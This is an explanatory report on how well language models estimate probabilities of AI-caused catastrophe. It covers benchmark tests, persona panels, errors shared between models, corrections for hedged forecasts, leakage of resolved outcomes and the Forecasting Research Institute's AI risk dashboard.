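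The researchers used three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, so that they could compare estimates with known answers. They hid one agent's success rate and asked five personas to estimate it from the other agents' rates and descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. The average of the other agents' success rates would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

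This is good evidence that models can use relevant information, but the task was much easier than estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The prompt contained the results of similar agents. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation with the true rates became negative on two of the three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen.

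Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human elicitations with language models. In one, Murray and colleagues had asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely attackers with AI assistance were to develop working malware. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the higher panel's by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The models and the experts disagreed more when they had to extrapolate, as the table of median estimates shows.

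| Quantity | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attackers, if they have the most capable AI considered | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker, same case | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050, high warming | 120 mm | about 65 mm | about 65 mm |

### How many opinions the models add

Five personas of one model provide close to a single opinion. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas of the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, and the mediated discussion reduced this to 0.5. Estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before the discussion and 4.4 after.

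Different models can also make the same mistake. One ransomware question included a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The human experts started from $550,000, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Discussion made the error worse on the Opus panel, where the one persona that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because its estimate was an outlier. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning. A clearer question removed the error, which averaging the two models' estimates would not have done.

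Shared errors reduce the effective sample size. If we assume that the errors of four models have a correlation of 0.8, the models are equivalent to 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent ones.

One extra opinion could be valuable if its errors were unrelated to the experts'. In the earlier example, the average of thirty experts had an error of 1.04 in log odds, mostly because the experts shared an error that adding more of them could not remove. Suppose the models' combined forecast has an error of the same size. Averaging the two forecasts would reduce the error to 0.74 if their errors were independent, but only to 0.99 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8.

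Evidence from ordinary questions suggests that language models' errors are partly independent of human forecasters' errors. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten copies of a model research each question separately and a supervisor model resolves their disagreements. On a set of prediction-market questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market price had a score of 0.111. A mixture with about one third of the weight on the system and the rest on the market price scored 0.106, better than either alone.

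Other results suggest that models and humans share errors. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. AI had solved one by November. Adding models to a human panel would not have corrected that forecast.

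An analyst shouldn't give each run of a model the same weight as an expert, because the number of runs is arbitrary. Suppose thirty experts all estimate 2% and every run of a model gives 6%. With four runs, the geometric mean of odds across all the answers is 2.3%. With 300 runs it is 5.4%, although the extra runs add no new information. It is better to combine the models' answers into one forecast and choose its weight separately, or to report that forecast next to the experts' median.

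Adding more models can make the combined forecast worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting systems with ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus. A team of the ten best systems finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind.

### Correcting forecasts that hedge

Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to pull their forecasts towards 50%. For example, a model might forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They suspect this comes from a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, which may reward caution. In one case, a model calculated a more than 99% chance that a swimming record would stand for the coming week, then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unknown events.

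The system corrects this by extremizing, using Platt scaling with no intercept and a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73). This turns 60% into 67% and 10% into 2.2%. To avoid overfitting, Alur and colleagues took the slope from earlier work by Neyman and Roughgarden instead of estimating it. They also tested fitted maps on the same 498 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark. Without correction, the average of the ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

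| Correction | Slope fixed in advance | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

(The middle column of results uses questions left out of the fit.)

The fixed slope did almost as well as one fitted to the benchmark itself. When fitted to a different set of questions, Platt scaling lost about half of its improvement and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its improvement. Both sets contained ordinary forecasting questions, which differ much more from questions about catastrophes than they do from each other.

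Caution from training probably explains only part of the correction. The best slope on these questions was 2.27 for the system and 1.72 for the superforecasters' median, although the superforecasters had no such training. Differences in evidence, the usual reason for extremizing a combined forecast, could explain much of the correction for the model as well.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%, so the result is weak evidence about small probabilities. Using a slope of 2.27 instead of 1.73 hardly changes the Brier score, but it turns a forecast of 6% into 0.2% instead of 0.8%.

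### What thousands of resolved questions provide

A large calibration set would nearly eliminate random error in the map. In the twelve-question example, the 95% interval for a corrected 0.1% ran from two in a million to 60%. With 4,000 independent questions of the same kind, the interval would extend by a factor of only about 1.4 in either direction, provided the straight line still holds at probabilities that low.

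The questions are rarely independent. Alur and colleagues built their set of 1,610 market questions by asking about 322 markets on five dates each, so it has only 322 outcomes, all from the same seven weeks. If those outcomes have an average correlation of 0.01, they carry as much information as 76 independent ones.

A model may also have access to the answers to resolved questions, either from its training data or from searching for evidence. When the researchers asked a search service for information about a company's shares with a cutoff of July 2024, it returned a price from July 2025. They estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and the Brier score worsened by only 0.55% in a deliberately pessimistic check. But with another model, 17% of the searches returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and the model appeared to have set a record.

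Leaked outcomes can hide miscalibration as well as inflate scores. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability to the event in each of 500 resolved questions. For 400 of them, its data already included the fact that the event didn't happen. The other 100 are real forecasts, and five of those events happen. The model looks perfectly calibrated because 1% of all 500 events happen, but the rate among its real forecasts is 5%. An analyst who left such forecasts uncorrected would understate the probability of catastrophe fivefold.

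*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming that models beat superforecasters relied on questions that had already resolved. Epoch AI points out that ForecastBench prevents answers from leaking through training data by asking about events whose outcomes are not yet known. The analyst then has to wait for the outcomes, which limits the calibration set to short-range questions. By the time these resolve, there may be a newer model that needs a different calibration map.

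Thousands of questions could still help with rare events. If a model gave a probability of 0.5% to each of 2,000 independent events, about ten should happen, which is enough to detect a large error at that level. But none of these events would be a catastrophe, so applying the map to catastrophes would still assume that the model's errors on them resemble its errors on elections or share prices.

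### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses language models to estimate catastrophic risk. Each week, four models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short reasons. At the launch in September 2026, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The dashboard reports their unweighted median.

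The table compares the launch forecasts with those of the human experts in the LEAP survey, who answered similar questions a few months earlier. Here, a catastrophe means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Event | Median of the four models | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |

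Almost all of the difference between the models' and experts' estimates seems to come from AI risk. Subtracting AI risk from the total leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, although the difference between two medians is not necessarily the median of the differences.

For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the single models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median was 6%, so the other two estimates were both between 4.5% and 7.5%. The three higher estimates seem to agree, but they may not be independent, because all four models come from OpenAI or Anthropic and can read the same web pages, including published expert forecasts.

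The dashboard's median also has no correction for hedging. Applying the slope of √3 would lower it from 6% to 0.8%, moving it from three times the experts' 2% to less than half. That correction could easily be wrong, because the models may have started from a base rate far below 50%. But the comparison shows that the models' higher number is not yet good evidence that the experts' number is too low.

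### Parity with superforecasters

The institute trusts the models mainly because AI forecasting has improved along with other AI abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often require judgment about unusual events.

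The institute cautions that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, because it last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024. It also notes that the rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap enough that the results are better evidence that AI matches superforecasters than that it surpasses them. The institute treats parity as only a partial reason to think that no other forecasting method is now better than AI, and it presents the dashboard as a supplement to eliciting forecasts from people.

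Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, fairly objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss their forecasts do better. But Wilson's comparison used current professionals, and their lead of 0.26 points over the ten best systems was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Together, the two tests make it plausible that at least the best systems roughly match skilled human forecasters on ordinary questions.

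The systems named in the July results came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, and none is among the four models on the dashboard. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems. Even if they caught up fully, that would not settle who is right about catastrophe, because superforecasters and specialists with similar records still disagreed widely about AI risk.

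The dashboard also includes estimates of the risk if AI improves faster than expected. With progress set at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. These conditional estimates are less trustworthy than the unconditional ones. According to Alexander, the institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is preparing a new test.

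### Unresolved questions in AI risk modelling

Language models could be most useful for filling in the many small estimates that a detailed risk model needs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to identify unresolved questions about risk models. These include how to structure a model and combine it with others, how much of the range of risks to cover, and how to elicit the estimates. Others are how to validate a model and keep track of its assumptions, and who should build, check and update it. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what that is.

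Validation is the hardest of these problems for a language model's estimate of catastrophe. A model can produce forecasts quickly and cheaply, but there are still too few catastrophes to check them against. Testing forecasts in a simulated world is a partial remedy. Alexander reports that researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. They can replay a game from the same position and see how often each outcome occurs.

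The same method could also generate rare disasters. If a model gives a civilization a 0.1% chance of collapse, about ten of 10,000 replays should end in collapse, which is enough to reveal a threefold error in either direction. This would test whether the model can estimate small probabilities, but a model that passes could still be wrong about how a real catastrophe would begin.
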